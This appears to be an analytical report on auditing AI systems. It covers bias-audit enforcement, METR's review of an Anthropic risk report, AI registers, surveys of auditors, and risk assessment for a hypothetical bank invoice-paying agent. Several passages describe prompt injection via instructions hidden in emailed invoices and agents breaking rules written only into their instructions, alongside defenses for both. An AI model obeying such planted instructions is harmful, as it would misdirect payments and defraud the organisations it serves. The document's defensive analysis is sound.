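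The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. It promised written procedures, staff training and better routing of complaints. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could matter most, because a reviewer who reads only the published summary cannot tell whether the auditor tested the tool the employer uses.

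### An outside check of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026, the testing group METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. Outsiders seldom get to make such a comparison. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models periodically, and one section of the August 2026 report covers the catastrophic risks that could arise if AI automates AI research.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR received the private version and extensive other data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included test scores for internal models, figures on computing power, forecasts and staff interviews.

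*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the report gave different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

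Anthropic's public statement, "Not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with its central estimate but understated how close to that factor the company thought it might be. The statement would be true of a speed-up of either 1.2 or 1.97, and well-informed outsiders had guessed low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The wording therefore affected how readers would judge the company's position against its own policy.

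METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

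METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore know that METR had better information than they do, but they cannot check whether another reasonable expert would have reached the same conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but the public might never learn of a harsher review that a company had vetoed. In the November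 review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it.

Outside review can also lead a company to correct its assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what the criticism changed, which they cannot do when a company revises a draft in private.

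No outside body forced Anthropic to give reviewers access to its files. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust with the right to request an external review had not requested one. Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing problems when it did not have to, provided that it is not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's access makes such an omission less likely in the section METR examined, but not in parts of the business it never saw.

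### Systems missing from the records

Researchers who study completed records can find weak answers, contradictions and omissions, but they may not know when a record was never made. Canada's government has more than 200 departments and agencies, but only 42 organisations appear in its AI register. The others might not use AI, or might not have reported it.

Systems can be missing from the register because of how an organisation defines AI. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications into short summaries for officers. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers relied on the summaries and issued generic refusals. Chinook does not appear by name in the register, and the department says it is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not an AI system. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out on purpose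 or listed it under another name.

New York's public bodies have similar gaps. City & State (2026) reported in August on a new audit in which the Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A 2025 audit had found that New York State lacked an effective framework for governing AI in its agencies. The city answered that its latest annual report, in March, had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That increase could reflect more thorough reporting, greater use of AI, or both, and it doesn't show how many tools went unreported.

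Financial auditors deal with this problem by testing in two directions. To check that the entries in a register are accurate, an auditor picks some entries and examines the systems behind them. This can't reveal a missing system, because every system in the sample was reported. To check that the register is complete, the auditor has to start from a different source, such as software contracts, and see whether each item appears in the register. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen contracts for AI software had no matching entry, the auditor could estimate that about 20% of such contracts were missing from the register, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 33%.

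Even this test would miss software that staff built themselves or got for free, as the New Orleans police did with Palantir's platform. It also cannot recover information that nobody wrote down. If border officers never recorded how they responded to each flag, an auditor could confirm that the flagging tool exists but could not work out how it affected travellers. Employers in New York City do not have to publish their reasons for deciding that Local Law 144 does not cover their software. If the law required a short public statement of those reasons, enforcement staff could check them even where no audit exists.

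## What interviews, surveys and literature reviews report

Few companies have to publish their assessments or audits, so outsiders learn about the work mainly from the people who do it. Interviews and case studies can show why an audit was difficult, which a finished report seldom does. Surveys cover many more organisations, but they depend on respondents knowing the answers and giving them honestly.

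### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, published ethics principles for its use of data and AI in November 2020. It underwent an audit against those principles in late 2021. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

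The company's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside firm carried it out. The auditors examined the company's governance and then, in more detail, selected projects. They relied on interviews with managers and on sample documents, and did not review source code, datasets or model outputs. This surprised some employees, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to secret data and can improve how a company builds future systems. They accept that it cannot verify a system's effects over time.

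Managers at AstraZeneca struggled to agree on what counted as AI. One said, "We are not doing any AI projects", and described the work as large-scale analytics using long-established statistical methods. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to processes that already ran well. The company settled on a list of examples, which showed that the rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial but not an ordinary statistical test.

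The list helped employees classify their own projects, but it did not give the company an inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select the projects they would examine closely. This is a serious weakness because a department could put forward its best-documented project, and nobody could infer from the sample how common a problem was across the company.

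Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff thought mainly of patients, and sales staff thought of money and contracts. Suppliers' systems were even harder to audit. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee answered, "We don't have access to that data." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company's rules apply only to systems it builds itself, its teams may send their most sensitive projects to outside partners.

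Much of the change happened before the auditors started. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and gave departments a reason to set up procedures they could show to an auditor. One interviewee worried that the team was concentrating too much on the audit. When the audit took place, some parts of the company still did not know about the document that explained the principles in practical terms. Mökander and Floridi list measuring outcomes among the main difficulties, so their study is evidence that an audit can change what managers do, but not that the audit made any AI system safer.

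The researchers were not fully independent of the company. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and its employees helped write *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a companion paper based on two years of observation. This relationship gave the researchers access that let them report unflattering details, such as the missing inventory. But the study covers only one company, and the audit took place a year before the release of ChatGPT.

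Newer research has found some of the same difficulties. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about five years of studies and found that practitioners still have limited training, uneven support from their organisations and few tools that suit their daily work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes part of the problem to poor records, noting that developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional.

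Verma and colleagues also distinguish auditability from explainability. Suppose nobody can explain why the bank's loan scorer gave an applicant a low score. If the bank kept the application, the score and the exact version of the model, an auditor could still rerun the case, change one detail at a time and compare the results. Without any of these, even a simple model would be hard to audit.

### Audits of whole systems

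AstraZeneca's auditors could not trace a supplier's system back to its data. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. It begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

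Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, most of them from six academic databases, and kept 58. They identify three places where parts meet, which they illustrate with hospital examples:

- **Between the components of one system.** Software passes patients' records to a diagnostic model and may introduce formatting errors that change the result.
- **Between a system and its surroundings.** Doctors decide how much weight to give the model's recommendations when they choose whom to treat first.
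- **Between AI systems.** A commercial language model summarises patients' records, and a second model uses the summaries to predict each patient's risk.

An auditor who tested only the loan scorer's model, on clean data, would miss that the scorer's software counts missing debt records as zero and that loan officers follow every score.

Of the 58 documents, 65.5% propose or outline a method instead of applying an existing one. The literature therefore contains far more suggestions for auditing whole systems than evidence of how well they work. Nearly three-quarters of the documents use an internal approach, and about a quarter (25.9%) discuss involving vendors. These shares add to about 100%, so "internal" may mean little more than that a document did not discuss vendors.

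Vendors matter most where one company builds on another's model. Davis and colleagues found that researchers usually assessed the provider's model and the deployer's use of it separately, and rarely had the two companies work together to trace a problem between them. They give the example of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. Even thorough testing of Claude's answers might not have revealed this risk.

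Davis and colleagues compare the documents with three conditions for audits in aerospace, where such audits have existed since the 1960s. Auditors must be independent outsiders, follow a recognised standard, and test at the level where a fault arises. A risk that arises in the whole aircraft therefore requires a test of the whole aircraft.

Most of the AI audits did not meet the first two conditions. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The audits did better on the third condition, but only because Davis and colleagues had selected documents that looked beyond the model. Still, one audit of "systems" for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, measured only how well the model performed. About one in ten documents assessed whether connected parts were compatible, and 6.9% assessed whether anyone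 had clear authority over decisions.

Aerospace is a demanding comparison. By definition, an internal audit cannot meet the first condition, and the industry's rules did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The comparison is more useful for the third condition, which internal auditors can meet if they have access to all the parts.

The review was published in August 2026, but its searches ended in November 2024, so it leaves out most of the recent work on AI agents. Davis and colleagues also excluded ISO standards and acknowledge that their search may under-represent work by industry. The percentages describe the published literature rather than what companies do, because a bank that audited whole systems every year but published nothing would not appear in the review.

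### What evaluation reports leave out

When someone does publish results, readers need to know how much the auditors could see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 reports on tests of leading AI models, written between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside groups. They scored how fully each report disclosed nine kinds of information, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The overall average was 0.86, and the scores for five of the nine were:

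| Information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Scope of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| Methods | 1.15 |
| The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access to the model, time and other resources | 0.35 |
| Selection of the evaluators, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

No report specified what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Four documents from Google DeepMind scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so disclosure varied widely even within one company. The scores measure openness, not the quality of the tests, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

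Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profit organisations and government bodies, including people who design evaluations and write the reports. Clients mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. Some reports contain little about the evaluators because the writers ran out of time or thought the technical details were enough. Outside evaluators need a company's permission to examine its private models, and the time this takes often conflicts with the company's wish to release a product quickly. Several experts wanted agreed timetables.

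Interviewees said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, so other evaluators get more use out of them. The interviews covered ten people chosen for their expertise, which is too narrow a sample to show how common these problems are. However, the rules give report writers little reason to disclose more, since only two of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks called for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources.

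### How many organisations audit their AI

The large surveys of auditors measure how worried auditors are, where they spend their time and whether their organisations have an AI policy. They do not give a reliable figure for how many organisations audit their AI or keep an inventory of it.

The most informative recent survey is the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, with answers from 797 heads of internal audit and senior auditors in Europe and the UK. They rated 16 risks, including a single category for digital disruption, new technologies and AI. This category ranked second for both importance and severity, but last for how well organisations manage it, with an average of 2.87 on a five-point scale. It ranked eighth for the time and effort auditors spend on it and twelfth for whether they cover it adequately. It ranked first for increases in coverage, so auditors seem to know that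 they are behind.

The results are similar worldwide. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Global Summary Risk in Focus* surveyed 4,073 senior internal auditors about risks and priorities. When asked for the five areas on which internal audit "spends the most time and effort", 32% named digital disruption, which includes AI, and 69% named cybersecurity, according to a briefing by the IIA. The share that audits AI could be higher than 32%, because a team can audit AI without spending much of its time on it, or lower, because digital disruption includes projects that have nothing to do with AI.

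*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports a poll by ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields. In the poll, 38% of respondents said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% said it had a limited policy, and 25% said it had none. The poll counts people, not organisations, so several respondents could work at the same company. ISACA sells qualifications in AI auditing, which gives it an interest in publicising gaps.

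Surveys of auditors' confidence come mostly from companies that sell products or advice to auditors. *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can't See* (2026), from the consultancy Gartner, reports that 83% of audit leaders consider AI governance a priority but only 34% feel confident in their ability to address it. It gives no sample size or question wording. *Focus on the Future 2026*, commissioned by the software company Optro, surveyed 213 audit leaders in North America and Europe. Only 28% were confident that they could audit AI risks effectively, according to Radical Compliance's *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times*, and 63% said their organisation had no formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. Even with a random sample, 213 answers would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the gap between 28% and 34% could be sampling error.

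A shortage of money may be part of the explanation. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, 30% of heads of audit said their funding was insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier.

Some published figures look much better because the question was broader. An interview in AI Magazine (2026) cites a survey in which 79% of organisations "audit or test AI models". A company that ran only one benchmark before buying a chatbot could also answer yes. Other surveys cover auditors' use of AI as a tool, which is different from auditing AI systems. An auditor might use a chatbot to summarise contracts, for example. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, 83% of 373 audit leaders planned to use more AI in their own work.

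### Comparing answers with records

People are good sources on their own experience. In ISACA's poll, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Even if the process exists, this is direct evidence of a problem, because many of these respondents work in fields that would have to respond to an incident. Interviews can also reveal obstacles that official reports would leave out, such as the AstraZeneca employee's failed attempts to get a supplier's data.

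Self-reports are much weaker evidence that a control works. Someone at AstraZeneca could truthfully have told ISACA that the company had an AI policy, while colleagues elsewhere had never heard of it. Auditors may also judge their own work generously. In the Chartered IIA survey, respondents rated their confidence that audit coverage was proportionate to the risk above 4 out of 7 on average for every risk, including AI, but they ranked AI near the bottom for adequate coverage.

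Differences in who chooses to answer a survey can also distort the result. Suppose 30% of organisations audit their AI. If 40% of those organisations reply to a questionnaire, but only 20% of the rest do, then 46% of respondents will be organisations that audit their AI (0.12 ÷ 0.26). A larger sample would not correct this error.

Records have tended to look worse on inspection than in official accounts. New York State's auditors found at least 17 potential violations where the city's own reviewers had found one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research that found the bias audits employers did publish varied widely in method. These findings don't directly contradict the surveys, which cover different organisations and questions, but they are a good reason not to treat a reported policy or audit as proof of effective oversight.

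Official records can also depend on self-reports. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but they have to answer questions about safeguards only for uses they decide could significantly affect people's rights or safety. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) traced 1,332 uses from the 2024 inventory to the 2025 one and found that agencies had to report on impact assessment in both years for only 26 of them, or about 2%. The inventory alone cannot show whether the other uses are harmless or whether agencies classified some of them too leniently.

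An organisation can check what its staff report more easily than an outsider can. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes an assessment of AI systems across an organisation's business units, in which researchers checked what staff had reported against internal documents. A bank's auditors could do the same by asking 50 departments whether anyone had audited their AI in the past year, and requesting the latest audit report from each one that said yes. If 40 said yes but only 25 could produce a report, the documented share would be 50%, compared with the 80% reported. The auditors could then read the reports to see how many audits had tested a system.

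## How well assessment questions fit agents

Impact assessments are easiest to write for a system like the loan scorer, which does one thing to one kind of person. The bank's invoice agent is harder to assess, even though it is a simple agent. It makes 2,000 payments a month and needs a person's approval only for those of 5,000 euros or more. The bank could answer every question on a form modelled on ISO/IEC 42005, but several answers would leave out something important.

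### A standard assessment of the invoice agent

The agent's intended use is easy to state, which is to pay invoices that match a purchase order. But what the agent can do depends on its permissions. If its payment tool accepts any account number, the agent can pay a stranger, even if the form states a different purpose. The loan scorer doesn't have this problem, because it can only return a score. For the agent, the assessors need a list of tools and permissions as well as a purpose.

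Forms like Canada's also have the assessor describe the decision that the system makes or supports. The invoice agent makes several decisions for each payment. It reads the amount, identifies the supplier, finds the order, judges whether the two match and sends the money. If it got each of these steps right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 4.9% of payments (1 − 0.99⁵) would involve a mistake, or 98 a month. Even a good description of a single payment can miss a problem. If a supplier splits a 9,000-euro bill into two, each payment looks correct, and only someone who looks at both can see the fault.

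The list of affected people fits the agent better. It would include suppliers, who may run short of cash if the agent wrongly holds back an invoice, and the finance staff who deal with the complaints. However, it leaves out people who can affect the agent. Anyone who can email an invoice to the bank can hide instructions in it telling the model to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. ISO/IEC's definition of foreseeable misuse also leaves out these outsiders, so assessors could follow the definition and still overlook a fraudster's invoice.

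On human oversight, the bank could truthfully write that a person approves large payments. If 100 of the 2,000 payments are for 5,000 euros or more, a person sees 5% of payments before the money leaves. Checking the other 1,900 at two minutes each would take about 63 hours a month, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

Finally, organisations approve an assessment on the assumption that the system will stay roughly the same. Suppose the bank later lets the agent correct suppliers' bank details, so that fewer payments bounce. The purpose, users and data are the same, so the bank may not think to reopen the assessment, but the agent can now redirect a supplier's money. The assessment template for agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for a new assessment whenever the agent's authority changes. The book divides authority into four parts: the data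 an agent can read, what it may infer, the tools it can use and the actions it can take.

IMDA, the Singapore agency, also recommends deciding in advance which changes require a review, such as a new model, a modified tool or a drop in performance. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions. This could be a mistake for the invoice agent. If the rule to refuse invoices that don't match an order is a single sentence in its instructions, editing that sentence could do more damage than changing the model.

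### Singapore's replacement questions

Singapore launched its framework for agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It added system complexity and the use of outside providers to the risk factors, and recommended that organisations monitor the people who approve an agent's actions.

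The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, what it can change, and whether anyone can undo the change. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, its exposure to untrusted material, and how much of it an outsider controls. Here is how the bank might answer the main questions, with some invented details:

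| What IMDA asks about | Answer for the invoice agent | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of actions | It reads invoices and orders, and makes payments | It can pay only accounts already in the supplier file, and cannot edit that file |
| Reversibility | The bank cannot count on getting a payment back | Payments wait until the end of the day, so that staff can cancel them |
| Autonomy | It decides what to do when an invoice and an order differ | It follows a fixed procedure and passes every mismatch to a person |
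| System complexity | It works alone but relies on orders from the purchasing system | An order created by another AI agent does not count as a match |
| Third-party parts | An outside company supplies the model and can update it | The provider gives notice of updates, and the bank retests the agent before using them |
| Approval checkpoints | A person approves single payments of 5,000 euros or more | A person also approves any payment that takes a supplier's unapproved total for the month to 5,000 euros or more |
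| Monitoring of approvals | The bank records each approval, but nobody analyses the records | Someone outside the finance team reviews how often and how fast the approver decides |

These answers are more useful than those on the standard form because nearly every one gives an auditor a limit to test. For example, an auditor could ask the agent to pay an account that is not in the supplier file and see whether the payment goes through.

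The new approval rule would catch the supplier who splits a 9,000-euro bill, because the second invoice takes the total past 5,000 euros. It would not catch a fraudster who controls several supplier accounts and bills a little from each, so the bank also needs a limit on total payments across all suppliers. One of the framework's case studies describes a similar limit at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, where an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it.

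Suppose the invoice agent's 1,900 smaller payments average 600 euros, or 1.14 million euros a month. A margin of about 10% would put the monthly ceiling at 1.25 million euros, compared with the almost 10 million it could pay out under the original rule. But software can make payments so quickly that a faulty agent could reach the monthly ceiling within an hour. A second ceiling of 100,000 euros a day, nearly twice the average for a working day, would limit the loss further and still leave room for busy days.

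How the bank enforces these limits matters as much as what they are. The developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of risks in agent products, typically relied on written instructions to tell an agent what it must not do. One worried that these rules were "not really constraints" because an agent could violate them. IMDA recommends building limits into the surrounding software wherever possible. If the payment system itself rejects unknown accounts, the agent cannot pay one even if it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the approver cannot be reached, since otherwise a fault in the approval system could let every large payment through.

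### Watching the person who approves

According to IMDA, a low override rate, meaning that people seldom reject or change what the agent proposes, may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Very short response times may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

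A low rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, as with the loan officers who rarely overrode the scorer. If 1% of the payments that reach the invoice agent's approver are wrong, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a month's 100 payments contain no errors, so an approver who rejects nothing may be doing the job perfectly. The bank can learn more from response times. Nobody can open an invoice, find the order and compare them in eight seconds, so a median of eight seconds would be strong evidence that the approver is not checking.

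Requiring more approvals may not improve oversight. The new rule on supplier totals would send the approver many more requests, most of them for ordinary bills from regular suppliers. If the number rose from 100 to 600 a month, the approver might check each one less carefully, including the large payments that the original rule was meant to protect. The bank could avoid some of the extra requests by setting a higher total for suppliers with a long and regular billing history.

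### Sorting actions by risk

The bank could also treat different kinds of invoice differently, as Dayos, a business software company, does with IT requests. In the case study that IMDA published, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

- **Tier 1**, about 60% of requests, includes password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer examines a selection every two weeks.
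- **Tier 2**, about 30%, includes failed connections between systems. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it.
- **Tier 3**, about 10%, includes security changes. The agent does not touch these.

For the invoice agent, the first tier might be small repeat bills from known suppliers, the second might be mismatches, and the third might be changes to bank details.

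The case study also shows how easy it is to misjudge reversibility. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the first new password to an impostor, the impostor could have copied confidential files long before the fortnightly review. Assessors need to consider whether the organisation can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

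The companies' case studies in the framework are a good source of ideas but weak evidence that the ideas work. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but its case study gives no figures for how often the agent made mistakes or how many of them the reviewers caught. Companies whose agents failed also had little reason to volunteer a case study.

### Agents that can do almost anything

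The bank can list what the invoice agent does because it designed the agent to do very little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the problem with broader agents, such as a "digital worker" that takes on whatever its colleagues ask. Conventional risk management requires an assessor to list a system's activities in advance, which is impossible for such agents. Many of them remain experimental because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent until they can list its activities, as the limits in the table do for the invoice agent. This is safer, but it removes much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

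The paper suggests two alternatives. In one, the organisation approves each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once. This gives the assessor something specific to judge, but it works only if the agent keeps to the plan and the plan is detailed enough. A plan to "resolve the supplier's complaint", for example, is too vague because it could cover either an apology or a refund of 50,000 euros.

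An organisation can also treat the agent like an apprentice, giving it more responsibility as evidence of good work builds up. Even if an agent completes 300 tasks without a serious error, the organisation can only be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%. For an agent that makes 2,000 payments a month, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 20 serious errors a month. The record also loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model, because the new model didn't complete any of those tasks.

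### Assessing an agent that someone else built

So far, the bank has known how its agent works, but if it buys the agent, many of the answers have to come from the provider. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much providers disclose. It covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents and records 45 kinds of information about each, using public documents and any corrections the companies sent. Eight of the 45 concern safety, evaluation and impact, such as whether an outside party had tested the agent.

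Of the resulting 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. Enterprise agents, the kind a finance department would be most likely to buy, had gaps in 69 of 104 entries, an average of about five out of eight per agent. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

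Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations of the agent itself. For most of the others, a buyer would have to rely on tests of the underlying model. Those tests might show that the model reads invoices accurately, but not whether the finished agent pays one twice when a supplier sends a reminder, because that depends on the agent's memory, tools and instructions.

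Staufer and colleagues found that security certificates are more common than safety frameworks. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates, has several certificates. HubSpot also reports that an outside company tested how easily someone could break in, but it has not published the methods or results. By default, a Breeze agent needs a person's approval before it acts, but a business can also set up agents that start automatically and run without approval. Neither HubSpot nor its customers have all the information a full assessment would need, because HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use Breeze and customers cannot inspect the model.

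Buyers can probably find out more than the index suggests. A blank entry means that the researchers found nothing public, but a bank negotiating a large contract might obtain test results in confidence. The index also describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, and much may have changed since. It leaves out agents built for a single field, such as a specialised invoice agent. Still, a small company with no bargaining power has little to go on except what providers publish.

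The published standards and lists of risks that a deployer could turn to also have gaps. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares its own list of AI risks with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. One of its categories covers risks specific to agents, such as unintended actions through tools and failures that spread between agents. The paper found a close match for at least one of these risks in five frameworks and a weaker match in two, the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework. The other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001, had no match. By contrast, 12 of the 18 had a close match for bias and fairness.

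The figure of 11 makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Four of the 11 are technical standards on single topics, such as transparency, and another is a vocabulary for data protection, so nobody would expect them to cover agents. Without these five, five frameworks match closely, two match less closely and six don't match at all. A framework can also apply to an agent without mentioning agents. If the invoice agent leaked a supplier's bank details, most of the frameworks would cover the leak under privacy. The comparison is the judgement of one company, Eticas, which sells AI audits and benefits if existing frameworks look inadequate.

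Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to timing, because most of the frameworks predate the spread of agents. They advise auditors to supplement the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 with newer frameworks written for agents, such as a list of the ten main security risks published by OWASP, a software security organisation. However, testing for a risk is much harder than listing it. They demonstrate their own method on a privacy risk, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses from its input in 0% of trials when it had seen no example of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. They grade a system on its worst result, because the average of 45% would have hidden both the 0% and the 84%. They publish no comparable worked example for an agent's actions.

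A deployer can still test and limit an agent without the provider's test results. The bank could run the bought-in agent on copies of old invoices, including duplicates, altered bank details and hidden instructions, and count the wrong payments. It could also impose its own limits on the agent. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default confines agents that come with bought-in software to that software, because the vendors may not have tested them across several companies' systems. IMDA advises deployers to ask providers for records of the agent's actions and for access rights that the deployer can narrow. If the provider refuses, it advises them to reduce the agent's role or choose another product. The invoice agent, for example, could prepare payments for a person to send.

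### Whether existing duties already cover agents

Even if all of this is true, agents may not need a new kind of assessment. IMDA itself describes agents as "software systems built on LLMs" (large language models) and calls their risks familiar. Several of the limits in the table are also much older than AI. Finance departments have long prevented the person who pays suppliers from editing the supplier file, because someone who could do both could invent a supplier and pay it. A bank that applied this rule to its invoice agent would reach the same limit without using a framework for agents.

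Data protection regulators take a similar view of responsibility. The UK regulator, the ICO, maintains in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations remain responsible for how they process personal data, even if they blame an agent for errors. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, treats agents as technical means of processing, not as legal actors, according to the news site Forkast. These rules apply to the invoice agent to some extent, because invoices contain the names and bank details of self-employed suppliers.

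The existing rules can also require a new assessment. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of the Spanish guidance, explains that an organisation must reopen its risk analysis when it introduces an agent, but will not always need a full data protection impact assessment. Another law firm's summary, Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, adds that irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending messages, need particular attention. At least one European regulator therefore already considers reversibility when applying the GDPR, although it looks like one of Singapore's new questions.

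Arguing in court that "the AI did it" is unlikely to succeed under data protection law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis funded by Microsoft, argues that an organisation that chooses to use an agent has decided how to process the data, and so is liable for what the agent does. It cites the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this. The system scored people and was not an agent, but the same defence seems unlikely to work better for an agent that the organisation had allowed to act.

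However, Reed and colleagues think the current rules will work badly for agents, because the rules are written for a responsible organisation that understands the risks and can control them. As with HubSpot and its customers, the developer and the bank each know only part of what matters, and a company in between may have adapted the model without fully understanding its weaknesses or how it will be used. All of them have commercial reasons not to share what they know. Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer as the main responsible party but extend some duties to its suppliers.

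The existing duties also leave gaps. Data protection law applies only to personal data, so it may not cover a duplicate payment to a large company. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. These requirements would be sensible for the bank, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the invoice agent is not one.

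The objection is therefore right about who is responsible and about many of the controls, but a duty to assess an agent does not specify which questions to ask. A bank could meet its legal duties by using Singapore's questions, or by taking a standard form and adding a list of permissions, a limit on total payments and a rule for reopening the assessment.

The law can even discourage organisations from monitoring their systems closely. Reed and colleagues point out that a regulator can use evidence from thorough monitoring to show that an organisation knew about a problem. If the bank measures how long its approver spends on each payment and finds a median of eight seconds, it has a strong reason to repair the control but also a record that the control failed. Without that measurement, it can claim after a fraud that it believed the approvals were working.

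## The records an agent must leave to be audited

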